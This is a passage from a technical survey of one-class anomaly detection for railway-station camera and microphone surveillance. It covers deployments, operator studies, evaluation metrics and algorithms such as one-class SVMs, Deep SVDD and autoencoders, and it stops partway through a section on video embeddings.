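# One-class anomaly detection in audio and video surveillance: methods, evaluation and civil liberties

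## One-class detection and why surveillance uses it

One-class anomaly detection finds unusual events without needing examples of them. A program builds a statistical description of ordinary data, compares new data with it, and flags whatever fits badly. Banks use various kinds of anomaly detection to catch card fraud, and factories use them to catch failing machines. In surveillance, the data come from cameras and microphones, and the flags go to a person in a control room.

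In a railway station, for example, a fixed camera and a microphone might record the concourse for several weeks, capturing commuters, a queue at the coffee stand, suitcase wheels, announcements and cleaners after midnight. Nobody labels the recordings. The software uses them to build a normality model, a learned description against which it compares all later footage and sound. Each new input gets an anomaly score, which measures how far it lies from the model. If a man climbs over the ticket barrier, or a window breaks at three in the morning, the score rises because little in the model resembles the new input. When the score passes a set threshold, the system sends an alert.

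Transit agencies have bought such systems. Starcic (2012), in *Artificial Intelligence Targets Bad Behavior*, described a five-year, $2 million contract under which San Francisco's Muni would put software called AISight into 12 stations, with 22 cameras in each. Its maker, BRS Labs, said the software needed a few weeks to learn what was normal for each camera, since a Friday afternoon looks different from a Sunday morning. It would then send operators a clip of five to ten seconds whenever activity departed from the pattern. Atlanta's transit agency, MARTA, paid about $4 million for the same product and planned to phase it in across all 38 stations, SecurityInfoWatch (2014) reported. Both accounts rely on the vendor and its customers at the time of purchase, so they are good evidence of the product's purpose but not of how well it worked.

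### Learning without counter-examples

One-class classification is older than its use in stations. Tax's doctoral thesis at Delft, *One-class classification* (2001), explains the idea with fruit. An ordinary classifier trained on apples and pears can sort new fruit into those two classes, but it will also label a clod of dirt as an apple or a pear because it cannot reject anything. A one-class classifier draws a boundary around the apples and pears together and rejects whatever falls outside.

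The thesis's subtitle, "Concept-learning in the absence of counter-examples", was already the title of a 1999 dissertation by Japkowicz. In *One-class classification*, Khan and Madden (2014) traced the term "single-class classification" to Minter in 1975 and "one-class classification" to Moya and colleagues in 1993. Other researchers worked on much the same problem under the names novelty detection or outlier detection.

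Tax's practical example was machine monitoring. Measurements of a healthy machine are easy to collect, but a full set of measurements of a faulty one would require breaking it in every possible way. Similarly, recordings of normal activity on a concourse are easy to collect, but a full set of abnormal events is not.

Tax pointed out that with only normal data, a designer can count how often the boundary wrongly rejects something normal, but not how often it wrongly accepts something abnormal. A boundary that accepted everything would never reject a normal object, but it would be useless. Tax therefore assumed that abnormal objects are spread evenly around the normal ones, in which case the best boundary is the smallest one that still holds most of the normal data. If real anomalies cluster somewhere else, a different boundary would work better, but nobody can find that out without examples.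 The station can use weeks of quiet recordings to estimate how often the detector will interrupt operators with false alarms, but not what share of assaults it will miss.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as "an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality", and expresses that concept as a probability distribution. If p(x) is the probability density of observation x under normal conditions, the anomalies are all x for which p(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a small cut-off. Nobody knows p for a station concourse, so the software has to estimate it from recordings, or at least estimate the boundary of the region where it is high. The density can also depend on context. For example, a hundred people running is likely at 8:29, just before a train leaves, but very unlikely at midnight.

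*A Survey of Single-Scene Video Anomaly Detection* (Ramachandra, Jones and Vatsavai, 2020) counts as anomalies both unusual sights and usual sights in unusual places or at unusual times. Riding a bicycle is normal on a bike path but anomalous on a similar-looking pavement. Because normality is specific to the scene, such a system is trained on one concourse instead of concourses in general.

### Why it appeals to surveillance

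Surveillance uses one-class detection partly because there are few examples of harmful events to train on. These events are rare on any one concourse and take many forms, including fights, falls onto the tracks, bin fires and events nobody has thought of. Ramachandra and colleagues consider it unrealistic to collect training video of every possible anomaly and expensive to collect even a few, while normal video is easy to collect.

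The other part is that cameras far outnumber the people watching them. Odobez (2012) described a control room with 28 monitors for more than 1,100 cameras. Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2013), in *Looking for trouble*, cite a survey of 11 British control rooms in which each operator had between 27 and 520 cameras. They also cite an older experiment with prison cameras, in which people caught 83 per cent of suspicious events when watching four monitors, 84 per cent with nine and 64 per cent with sixteen. *Not the Usual Suspects* (2010), a field study of 13 control rooms, also found too many cameras and too few operators.

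Operators watch the places where they expect trouble. Stainer and colleagues fitted eye-trackers to two police operators in Dundee, whose room received about 100 camera feeds. Both spent more than 90 per cent of their time looking at a single monitor whose feed they chose themselves, and they hardly glanced at the wall of screens. They picked nightclubs at night and rarely in the morning. The sample is small, with two people recorded for fifteen minutes a shift, but the pattern fits what Gill and Spriggs (2005) found when they evaluated British CCTV schemes. Cameras in quiet residential areas, which shared a control room with over a hundred others, got even less than their proportionate share of monitoring. A detector that runs on every feed would cover the cameras nobody has selected.

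Ramachandra and colleagues go further and argue that a computer would clearly do this job better, because people find it hard to watch an uneventful feed for long. The evidence that people get worse over time is more mixed. Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, showed a 90-minute video to 42 professional operators and 31 novices. The viewers detected half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. Yet only the novices and generalists got worse as time went on; operators who specialised in that kind of surveillance held their performance for the first hour and then improved. These studies establish that people miss a great deal. They do not show whether a one-class detector would have caught what people missed, and a person still has to look at each clip it sends.

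Crocco, Cristani and colleagues (2014), in *Audio Surveillance*, point out that a microphone can pick up sound from all directions, works in the dark, and produces far less data than a camera. It can also pick up shouts and gunshots, which may leave little or no trace on video. But background sound varies more than a background image does, and sounds overlap and echo, so normality is harder to define.

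### Other systems that watch the same concourse

Several kinds of software go under labels such as "behaviour detection" or "anomaly detection", and evidence about one seldom carries over to another.

A **one-class detector** learns from normal recordings only. On the concourse, it might flag a man lying in the middle of the hall because nobody lay there during the training weeks. Video researchers usually call this approach "semi-supervised" detection. *The Evolution of Video Anomaly Detection* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its main faults are a high rate of false alarms, since anything absent from training may look anomalous, and such dependence on the scene that a slight rotation of the camera can ruin its performance.

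A **known-event detector** learns from examples of listed events. For instance, a gunshot detector attached to the concourse microphone will ignore a ceiling panel crashing to the floor unless the crash sounds like a shot. *Deep Learning for Video Anomaly Detection* (2024) puts violence detection in this group, which it calls "fully supervised", meaning that people have marked each abnormal example precisely. Many deployed products are of this type, though the alert alone may not show this. According to SecurityInfoWatch, a bag left behind or a passenger walking onto the tracks could set off MARTA's software. A known-event detector could have both events on its list, but AISight was supposed to flag them because they broke the learned pattern.

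A **weakly supervised detector** learns from whole videos that people have labelled normal or anomalous, without marking when or where the anomaly occurs. UCF-Crime, a standard dataset, has 1,900 videos covering 13 kinds of anomaly. On the concourse, such a system might flag a scuffle by the ticket machines because it resembles footage found mainly in the anomalous training videos. Gao and colleagues report that these detectors usually outperform one-class detectors and cope better with a change of scene, but someone has to collect anomalous videos to train them.

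A **training-free detector** uses a large pretrained model that links images with language, and it is not trained on footage from the concourse. On its first day it could flag a person waving a knife, from general knowledge or a written instruction. Gao and colleagues criticize its heavy computing demands. The subtitle of *PARSEE-VAD* (2026), *Efficient Training-Free Online Video Anomaly Detection*, shows that researchers are still trying to reduce them for live video. The term "training-free" has changed meaning since 2020, when Ramachandra and colleagues used it for programs that pick out the oddest stretches of whatever recording they receive.

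**Face recognition** identifies individuals. It converts a face into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the face, and compares it with stored embeddings. On the concourse, it could pick out a wanted person standing quietly in the coffee queue, whom a one-class detector would not normally flag. The head of BRS Labs told Starcic that AISight registered a human as a human and collected no facial information.

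The borders are not perfectly clean. "Open-set" detectors, for instance, train on some known anomalies and aim to catch unfamiliar ones too.

### From sensor to human response

A one-class system works as a chain, and each link can fail separately.

Cameras and microphones capture the raw signal, and software reduces it to features, numbers that summarise what matters. Examples are the speed and direction of movement in each patch of the image, the loudness in each frequency band, or an embedding from a neural network. During training, the software builds the normality model from these features. During detection, it computes the same features from live footage and sound and scores them against the model.

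The anomaly score is a matter of degree. Ramachandra and colleagues give the example of a tall man in a red shirt walking at one metre per second. That exact combination may never have occurred in training, but he resembles other pedestrians and should score low. A man three metres tall, or one moving at ten metres per second, should score far higher. The researchers also want the score tied to a region of the image, because an operator who learns only that something in a crowded frame is odd may not find it.

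The threshold turns the score into a decision, and a person has to choose it or the rule that sets it. Crocco and colleagues describe the simplest rule for sound, which is to record a long stretch of background and set the threshold so that only louder sounds pass. Adam, Rivlin and colleagues describe an early video system in *Robust Real-Time Unusual Event Detection Using Multiple Fixed-Location Monitors*. It had many small monitors, each gathering simple statistics at its own spot in the image and raising an alert when its current measurement was unusual. The system combined these alerts into a single decision.

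After an alert, an operator watches the clip and decides whether to dismiss it, keep watching, or send someone. The operator must judge whether something is wrong, because the software has only measured distance from a model.

When a camera is knocked, its view shifts, every feature changes, scores rise, and the system issues alerts although nobody on the concourse has done anything. BRS Labs sold this sensitivity as a benefit, a free check on broken or displaced cameras, but Gao and colleagues list it as a weakness.

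### Measuring accuracy

Suppose that testers play the concourse system 15 one-minute clips, five with anomalies and ten without. The anomalous clips score 95, 85, 70, 60 and 30. The normal ones score 75, 65, 50, 40, 35, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5. The **detection rate** is the share of anomalous clips that score above the threshold, and the **false-alarm rate** is the share of normal clips that do. Both depend on where the threshold sits:

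| Threshold | Anomalous clips flagged | Detection rate | Normal clips flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 68 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 55 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 28 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 5 of 10 | 50% |

Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the **ROC curve** (receiver operating characteristic). The area under it, the **AUC**, summarizes the curve as one number, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous clip scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Here there are 5 × 10 = 50 pairs, and the anomalous clip scores higher in 42 of them, so the AUC is 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Video researchers usually report a frame-level AUC, computed over individual frames instead of clips.

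The **equal-error rate** is the error rate at the threshold where the system misses the same proportion of anomalies as it flags of normal clips. At a threshold of 55, the system misses one anomaly in five and flags two normal clips in ten, so the equal-error rate is 20 per cent.

Neither summary number determines which threshold the station should use. Gao and colleagues argue that a missed anomaly can be far worse than a false alarm, which favours a low threshold, but control-room staff have to watch every clip it flags. The two numbers also don't give the precision, the share of alerts that are correct, which also depends on how often real anomalies occur in the stream (the base rate).

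### Unusual, unlawful and dangerous

All of these measures need someone to decide beforehand which clips count as anomalous, usually by how rare the events in them are. On a concourse, an act that is rare, unlawful or dangerous often lacks at least one of the other two properties.

The Subway dataset, an early collection of video from a station entrance and exit, labels a janitor cleaning the walls as an anomaly, along with people jumping the turnstiles. The cleaning is unusual but harmless. The benchmark counts flagging the janitor as a correct detection, but in a working control room the same alert is a false alarm because it needs no response.

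Theft, by contrast, is harmful but may not look unusual. Hospedales et al. (2011) list shoplifting among the behaviours of most interest in surveillance, and note that such acts may be deliberately subtle. A thief who takes a purse from an open bag in the rush-hour crowd stands, walks and leaves much as everyone else does, and on a camera across the hall the theft may look like two commuters standing close together. The anomaly score can stay low throughout, and lowering the threshold would mostly flag more harmless oddities.

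A one-class detector can also miss a clearly visible offence when that offence is common. If dozens of people jump the ticket barriers at a station every day during the training weeks, barrier-jumping becomes part of the normality model, and the system will treat it as ordinary behaviour there.

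## How an algorithm draws a boundary around normal data

Several kinds of algorithm can build a normality model, and none depends on the type of sensor. Each works on windows, which are short stretches of sound or video that other software has reduced to features. In the simplest case, a window has a single feature, such as how fast someone crosses a concourse.

### Distance from the average

Suppose that walking speeds during the training weeks average 1.4 metres per second, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.3. If the speeds follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, those two numbers are the whole normality model. The software scores a new speed x by counting how many standard deviations separate it from the average:

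z = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. A runner at 3.5 m/s scores (3.5 − 1.4) / 0.3 = 7, and a slow walker at 0.8 m/s scores −2. In a Gaussian distribution, 95 per cent of values score between −1.96 and 1.96, which corresponds to speeds from 0.81 to 1.99 m/s. A detector that flags everything outside that band flags both people, although the slow walker misses it by only about a centimetre per second. The band excludes 5 per cent of normal passengers by design, so a station with 10,000 passengers a day would produce about 500 flags, half of them for people walking slowly.

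This is the density rule p(x) ≤ τ in another form. The Gaussian density is

p(x) = exp(−z²/2) / (σ√(2π))

and it falls as z moves away from zero in either direction. Many detectors use −ln p(x) as the anomaly score, so that a low density gives a high score. For a Gaussian, that score equals z²/2 plus a constant.

Most windows have several features, and features often vary together. People who walk faster usually take longer steps, for example. Suppose that step length averages 0.70 metres with a standard deviation of 0.08, and that its correlation with speed is 0.8. Two passengers both walk 1.5 standard deviations faster than average. One takes steps 1.5 standard deviations longer than average, and the other takes steps 1.5 standard deviations shorter. Each measurement lies inside its own 95 per cent band, but few people hurry in short steps. The Mahalanobis distance d takes the combination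 into account:

d(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Now x and μ are lists, one entry per feature, and the ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the product is a single number. S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, S⁻¹, shrinks differences in directions where normal data vary a lot and stretches them where normal data hardly vary. The passenger with long steps gets a distance of 1.6 and the one with short steps 4.7. With the limit set at about 2.45, which contains 95 per cent of a two-feature Gaussian, only the second passenger is flagged. According to the 2020 review by Ruff and colleagues, using this distance amounts to fitting one Gaussian to all the features together. It captures only linear relations between pairs of features.

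A single Gaussian also has a single peak. Under the walking-speed model, a speed of 3.5 m/s or more should occur about once in 800 billion passengers, yet people run for trains every day. A Gaussian mixture allows for several groups:

p(x) = q₁N(x; μ₁, S₁) + … + q_K N(x; μ_K, S_K)

A Gaussian mixture model gives a data point x the density p(x) = Σₖ q_k N(x; μ_k, S_k), summed over K groups, where q_k is the share of the data in group k and N(x; μ_k, S_k) is a Gaussian density with that group's average and covariance. In *Unsupervised Detection of Anomalous Sound based on Deep Learning*, Koizumi, Saito and colleagues (2018) list mixtures among the standard models in earlier work on anomalous sound, where the score is −ln p(x).

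Suppose 97 per cent of people on the concourse walk as before and 3 per cent run, at an average of 3.3 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.5. The runner's score drops from 24.2 under the single Gaussian to 3.8 under the mixture. Somebody moving at 2.4 m/s, faster than most walkers but slower than most runners, now scores 4.6 and counts as more anomalous than the runner.

Someone has to choose K, and according to the 2020 review, fitting mixtures is awkward in practice. Kernel density estimation, an alternative, places a small bump on every training example and adds the bumps up. Both methods need far more data as the number of features grows. If each feature is divided into ten ranges, five features give 100,000 combinations and ten give ten billion, so 100,000 training windows would leave nearly all of the ten billion empty. Neural networks called normalizing flows can compute a density exactly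 for many features, but according to the review they often assign high likelihood to anomalies, apparently because low-level detail dominates the calculation.

### A boundary without a density

A full probability density gives the likelihood of every possible input, but a detector mainly needs to know which inputs lie outside the normal region. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues argued in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* that estimating the density first means solving a harder problem than necessary. Their one-class support vector machine learns the boundary directly.

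It starts by placing every training window in a new space with many more dimensions, where a flat plane can do the work of a curved boundary in the original features. The software never computes positions in that space. It only needs a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two windows. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / h²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary distance between two lists of features, and h is a width that somebody has to choose. The kernel equals 1 for identical windows and approaches 0 for very different ones.

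The algorithm then looks for the plane that separates the training windows from the origin, the zero point of the new space, by the widest margin. It solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ⟨w, Φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

Here n is the number of training windows, xᵢ is the i-th window, and Φ(xᵢ) is its position in the new space. The vector w sets the direction of the plane, ρ sets its distance from the origin, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. The slack ξᵢ is zero for a window on the normal side of the plane and positive for one on the wrong side. The first two terms push the plane away from the origin and tight against the data. The last term penalizes every window on the wrong side, and ν, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of that penalty.

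Separating the data from the origin makes sense with a Gaussian kernel, which maps every window to a point at distance 1 from the origin. Every pair of windows has a positive inner product, so all the data lie on one patch of a sphere. An input unlike anything in training has an inner product near zero with all the training windows, so it falls on the origin's side of the plane.

Once the software has solved the problem, it classifies a new input with the decision function

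f(x) = sign( Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ )

where the weights αᵢ add up to 1 and are often zero for most windows. The windows with non-zero weights are the support vectors, and the software can throw the rest away. If f(x) is +1 the input is normal, and if it is −1 the input is an anomaly.

In the walking-speed example, suppose the training speeds are spread between 0.8 and 2.0 m/s, h = 1, and ν is small enough that the boundary includes every training speed. The support vectors are the two extreme speeds, each with weight 0.5. The weighted sum is 0.62 at either extreme, so ρ is 0.62. At 1.4 m/s the sum is 0.70, which is above ρ, so a walker at that speed is normal. At 3.5 m/s the sum is 0.05, which is below ρ, so the runner is an anomaly.

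Schölkopf and colleagues proved that the parameter ν is an upper bound on the share of training points outside the boundary and a lower bound on the share that become support vectors. With ν = 0.01 and 100,000 training windows, at most 1,000 windows fall outside the boundary and at least 1,000 become support vectors. With enough data, and under mild conditions, both shares converge to ν, so about 1,000 windows will fall outside even if nothing unusual happened during the training weeks. If each window lasts a second and later recordings resemble the training ones, about 36 windows an hour will fall outside, though a separate alert threshold can keep most of them from the operator. ν does not limit how many real anomalies the detector misses.

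Schölkopf and colleagues tried the method on 2,007 handwritten digits, with ν at 5 per cent and each digit's assigned label added to its features. The 20 digits it ranked as the worst outliers were mostly badly formed or mislabelled. The researchers also found that changing the kernel width could bring outliers into the normal region. A narrow kernel produces a small region around each training point, while a wide one produces a single loose region around them all. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf et al., 2001) gives a fuller account and describes how to solve the problem by adjusting the weights two at a time.

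### The smallest sphere

Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, used a sphere in place of the plane. Support vector data description finds the smallest sphere that holds most of the training data:

minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

R is the sphere's radius and c is its centre. Tax and Duin used a constant C in place of 1/(νn). The software accepts a new input if its distance from c is at most R. A kernel lets the boundary take almost any shape in the original features. Without one, the boundary is a sphere, which fits most data badly.

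With a Gaussian kernel, the sphere and the plane give the same boundary. This is because the kernel maps all the data onto the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and a plane and a second sphere can cut the same cap from that surface. With other kernels, the boundaries can differ. Tax and Duin found that with a polynomial kernel the most remote objects dominate, so the enclosed region becomes very large and includes a lot of empty space.

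Tax and Duin also gave a quick estimate of the false-alarm rate, the number of support vectors divided by the number of training windows. The estimate works because removing a support vector from the training data can shrink the sphere so that it excludes that window, while removing any other window leaves the sphere unchanged. Misses can't be measured with normal data, so *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers* describes scattering artificial outliers evenly through a larger sphere and counting how many the boundary accepts. This measures how much space the boundary encloses, and it predicts misses only if real anomalies are evenly spread, as Tax assumed. *Support Vector Data Description* (Tax and Duin, 2004) shows how to use a few real anomalies, if any are available, to tighten the sphere.

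Both methods become expensive with large datasets, since 100,000 windows form about five billion pairs to compare. They also depend on features that somebody has designed well. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, replaced the kernel with a neural network that learns its own features. Their method, Deep SVDD, trains the network to place normal data close to a fixed centre:

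minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ_ℓ ‖W_ℓ‖²

Here φ(xᵢ; W) is the network's output for window i, W is the set of all its weights, W_ℓ is the weights in layer ℓ, and λ controls a penalty on large weights. The anomaly score of a new input is its squared distance from the centre, ‖φ(x; W) − c‖². A "soft-boundary" variant also learns a radius and uses ν as before.

This objective has a trivial solution. If the network maps every input to the centre, all the distances are zero and the objective is perfectly met, but a runner, a fire and an empty hall get the same score. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and proved that it can happen in three ways. If training can move the centre, the network can set all its weights to zero and the centre can move to match the constant output. If the network has bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds whatever its input, it can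 produce the centre from those alone. If its units have an upper limit on their output, they can saturate at that limit and behave like constants. The recommended design therefore fixes the centre before training, usually at the average output of the untrained network, and leaves out bias terms and units with an upper limit.

These precautions may be stricter than necessary. *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (2022) reports an experiment in which a detector with a movable centre and bias terms performed much better than the recommended design. The paper attributes this to training having stopped at a useful solution before reaching the collapsed one. But the network had only three hidden units and was trained on 100 points, so this is weak evidence about a large network that trains for days on station footage.

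Learning the features does not always help. Ruff and colleagues trained detectors on one class of small images at a time and treated the other nine classes as anomalies. On handwritten digits, the AUC averaged over the ten classes was 0.948 for Deep SVDD and 0.913 for the older kernel method. Neither did well on colour photographs of animals and vehicles, where both averaged 0.648. The comparison slightly favoured the older method, because the researchers tuned its kernel width on some labelled test images.

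### Distance to the nearest example

A detector can also skip the boundary and simply store the training windows. It scores a new input by its distance to the closest one:

s(x) = minᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖

If the fastest person in the training recordings moved at 2.0 m/s, a runner at 3.5 m/s scores 1.5, the distance to the nearest training example. Many versions average the distance to several neighbours, so that a single stray example matters less. *BAAF* (McIntosh and Albu, 2026) describes the common form for images, in which a pretrained network turns each small patch of the image into an embedding and the detector compares it with stored embeddings of normal patches. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the normal region. However, the store grows with the training data, and when each example has very many features, the distances between points tend to become similar, which makes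 the nearest neighbour less informative.

### Errors in copying

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Koizumi and colleagues write the two steps as an encoder E, which turns the input x into a shorter code u = E(x), and a decoder D, which turns the code back into an approximation D(u). Training on normal data minimises the average reconstruction error, and the same error becomes the anomaly score:

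s(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

The network is meant to learn the regularities of normal data and copy anomalies badly because they lack those regularities. How well this works depends on the amount of compression. Ruff and colleagues pointed out in a 2018 paper that an autoencoder without compression learns to copy any input. One that compresses every input to the same fixed value can only return the average. The best setting lies somewhere between and is hard to find without examples of anomalies.

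Even a well-compressed autoencoder can copy an anomaly well if the anomaly follows the same regularities as normal data. The two walking features show how. Measured in standard deviations from their averages, speed and step length tend to rise and fall together, so the best simple autoencoder with a one-number code stores the average of the two and writes that number back for both:

| Passenger | Speed | Step length | Mahalanobis distance | Reconstruction error |
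|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk, long steps | +1.5 | +1.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Brisk, short steps | +1.5 | −1.5 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Runner, steps of 1.26 m | +7 | +7 | 7.4 | 0 |

The autoencoder flags the passenger with short steps, who breaks the rule that speed and step length increase together, but it reconstructs the runner perfectly because a runner's steps lengthen with speed. Deep autoencoders learn far more complicated rules, but Koizumi and colleagues warn of the same effect. Training lowers the error on normal sounds but does nothing to raise it on anomalous ones, so a network that generalises well may reconstruct both accurately.

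To fix this, they simulated anomalies. They modelled a wide range of machine sounds, drew samples from that model, kept the ones that were unlikely under the model of normal sound, and trained the autoencoder to score them highly. On synthetic data this improved detection at low false-alarm rates. The method worked on machine noise, where recordings of many other machines gave a reasonable idea of what "not normal" might sound like. Using it in a railway concourse would require a similar guess about what is abnormal there, and the detector's performance would depend on how good that guess was.

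### When the training data contain anomalies

All these methods assume that the training recordings are normal, or nearly so. Nobody checks several weeks of video to make sure. Ruff and colleagues, in the 2020 review, write the realistic case as a mixture:

p(x) = (1 − η) p⁺(x) + η p⁻(x)

Here p⁺ is the density of normal data, p⁻ is the density of anomalies, and η is the contamination rate, the share of anomalies in the training data. The larger η is, the more the learned boundary shifts to include them.

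Suppose people at one station regularly cross the tracks as a short cut, and this appears in 2,000 of the 100,000 training windows. With ν = 0.01, the one-class support vector machine can leave at most 1,000 windows outside the boundary, so at least 1,000 of those showing a crossing must fall inside it. The crossings look much alike, so the next person to cross will probably pass as normal, like the daily barrier-jumpers.

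Conversely, the detector may flag a harmless act because it is rare. If a choir sings on the concourse and appears in 20 of the windows, all 20 can be among the 1,000 that the boundary leaves out, and the detector will flag the choir whenever it comes back. Recording for longer does not help if the choir stays equally rare. In ten million windows it would appear 2,000 times, but the boundary could leave out 100,000. Raising ν to exclude more of the track crossings would also exclude more acts like the singing and cause more false alarms.

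The choice of algorithm changes these outcomes. If a detector scores by the single nearest neighbour, one choir performance or one assault in the training data is enough to make the next one look normal. The soft-boundary version of Deep SVDD can leave some windows outside its sphere. *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2023) explains that the basic version assumes the data are normal and averages the distance over every window, so it pulls anomalies towards the centre too. The basic version did slightly better in the 2018 experiments, but Ruff and colleagues suggested that this was because their training data contained no anomalies. Data from a busy station are unlikely to be so clean.

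McIntosh and Albu measured how much contamination can harm one-class detectors, though they used industrial inspection photographs, not surveillance footage. They trained eight detectors on data in which 10 per cent of the images were anomalous, with and without a filter that first tries to remove the anomalies. The filter raised the average AUC by 0.171. It splits the training data at random into several subsets, trains a separate detector on each, and uses each detector to score the images it was not trained on. It discards any image that most of the detectors scoring it classify as anomalous, then trains a final detector on the remaining images.

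The filter relies on anomalies being rare and unlike one another, so that a scratch in one bag does not teach the detector to accept a dent in another. Track crossings are common and alike, so they would appear in every bag, every detector would learn to accept them, and the filter would keep them. McIntosh and Albu report that the method tolerated some violation of this assumption in their tests. They also note that contamination hardly matters when the anomalies in training differ from later ones, but that a match becomes much more likely the longer a system runs. This applies to a fixed camera that watches the same platform for years.

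The filter also discards normal images that are poorly represented in the other bags. McIntosh and Albu accept this loss because one-class detectors usually need little data. The loss may matter very little for pictures of screws, but on the concourse the filter would remove the choir from the training data even if the recordings had captured it. The 2020 review notes that some detectors can update themselves after someone investigates an alert and records whether it was correct, so an operator could, in principle, teach the system to ignore the choir by dismissing it once.

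## How camera footage becomes an anomaly score

The algorithms in the previous section start from a handful of features, but a camera outputs pixels. A colour frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels holds about 2.8 million numbers, so at 25 frames a second the concourse camera produces 69 million numbers every second. A few weeks of recordings cover only a tiny part of a space with that many dimensions. Video methods therefore differ mainly in how they reduce the picture before comparing it with normal footage. Some measure how well a neural network can copy or predict the pixels, some turn patches of the image into embeddings, some keep only the people and objects, and since about 2024 some have described the picture in sentences.

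The later steps vary less. The software usually scores each patch or object separately, and a common choice for the whole frame's score is the highest of these, smoothed over neighbouring frames so that a momentary flicker has little effect. Taking the highest score makes crowds look more anomalous, even when nobody is behaving oddly. Suppose each passenger independently has a 1 per cent chance of scoring above some level. A frame with two passengers will contain such a score about 2 per cent of the time, and a frame with 40 about 33 per cent of the time.

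### Hand-made motion features

Before deep learning, researchers designed features by hand, often for one particular dataset. Many measured motion. A technique called optical flow estimates how far and in which direction each pixel has moved from one frame to the next. The software then counts how many pixels in a patch moved in each direction. A modern version sorts the pixels into 13 bins, 12 for directions and one for pixels that hardly moved.

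At the ticket barriers, where almost everyone walks the same way, nearly all the moving pixels fall into one or two direction bins. A person pushing back through the barrier adds pixels to the opposite bin, and a Gaussian, a one-class support vector machine or a nearest-neighbour search can turn the unusual counts into a score. The method needs little computation and is easy to check, but it measures only what its designer chose to measure. A man standing still produces the same counts whether he is holding a knife or a newspaper. The method also counts shadows and reflections as movement. Gao and colleagues report that hand-made features held up poorly in complex, changing scenes.

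### Copying and predicting frames

Deep learning let researchers work directly with pixels. A frame-reconstruction detector is an autoencoder that takes a short sequence of consecutive frames, and its anomaly score is the reconstruction error averaged over the pixels.

Averaging the error over the whole frame can hide a small anomaly. A man climbing over the barrier might cover 60 by 150 pixels, about 1 per cent of the frame. If the error on those pixels is five times the usual level, the frame's average error rises by only 4 per cent, while a flickering ceiling light that raises the error everywhere by 10 per cent raises the average by the same 10 per cent. Scoring small patches and using the highest score reduces this problem, but any noisy patch can then raise the frame's score.

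The other weakness is the one described in the previous section, that a network can copy things it has never met. Future-frame prediction makes the task harder. The network receives a few frames and has to produce the next one, which it then compares with what the camera actually recorded. Researchers often express the error as a peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² / e)

Here M is the largest value a pixel can take and e is the mean squared error. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an error of 0.001 gives 30 decibels and an error of 0.01 gives 20, so a lower decibel value means a more anomalous frame. Many experiments rescale the results so that the frame with the largest error in each test video scores 1 and the frame with the smallest scores 0. A live system cannot do this because the recording has no end.

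Prediction is good at catching sudden movement, since a network trained mostly on footage of people walking will predict the wrong position for a runner. It is bad at detecting anything that stays still. Once somebody has left a bag in a hall, each frame looks just like the last one, so the network can predict the next frame almost perfectly by copying the last one. The error may rise while the person puts the bag down, but then it falls back to normal for as long as the bag stays there. Normal events can also raise the error if they are hard to predict, such as a departures board changing.

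Memory-augmented autoencoders attack the copying problem in another way. During training, the network builds a store of typical codes, m₁ to m_N, from normal footage. When a new input arrives, the encoder produces its code u as before, but the decoder never receives u. It receives a blend of the stored codes:

û = Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(sim(u, mᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(u, mⱼ))

The function sim measures how similar two codes are, so the stored codes most like u get the most weight. The anomaly score is the error of the copy that the decoder makes from û. The runner from the previous section, whose speed and step length were both 7 standard deviations above average, shows why this helps. If the memory contains only codes between −2 and 2, the range of the training walkers, no blend can exceed 2, because the weights are positive and add up to 1. The best possible copy has both features at 2, and its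 error is 5² + 5² = 50, compared with 0 for the simple autoencoder.

Real codes contain many numbers, and a blend of enough stored codes can still imitate something unfamiliar, so designers usually force most of the weights to zero. If the store is too small, though, the network also copies ordinary scenes badly. In *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested MemAE, a well-known detector of this type, on footage of a busy pedestrian crossing, and the regions it marked as anomalous were usually normal. They also note that frame reconstruction and prediction have the practical drawback that someone must train a deep network for every new scene.

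### Distances between embeddings

A detector can avoid this by using the nearest-neighbour method from the previous section, which compares embeddings from a pretrained network with stored embeddings of normal footage. The stored embeddings are all it learns from the concourse.

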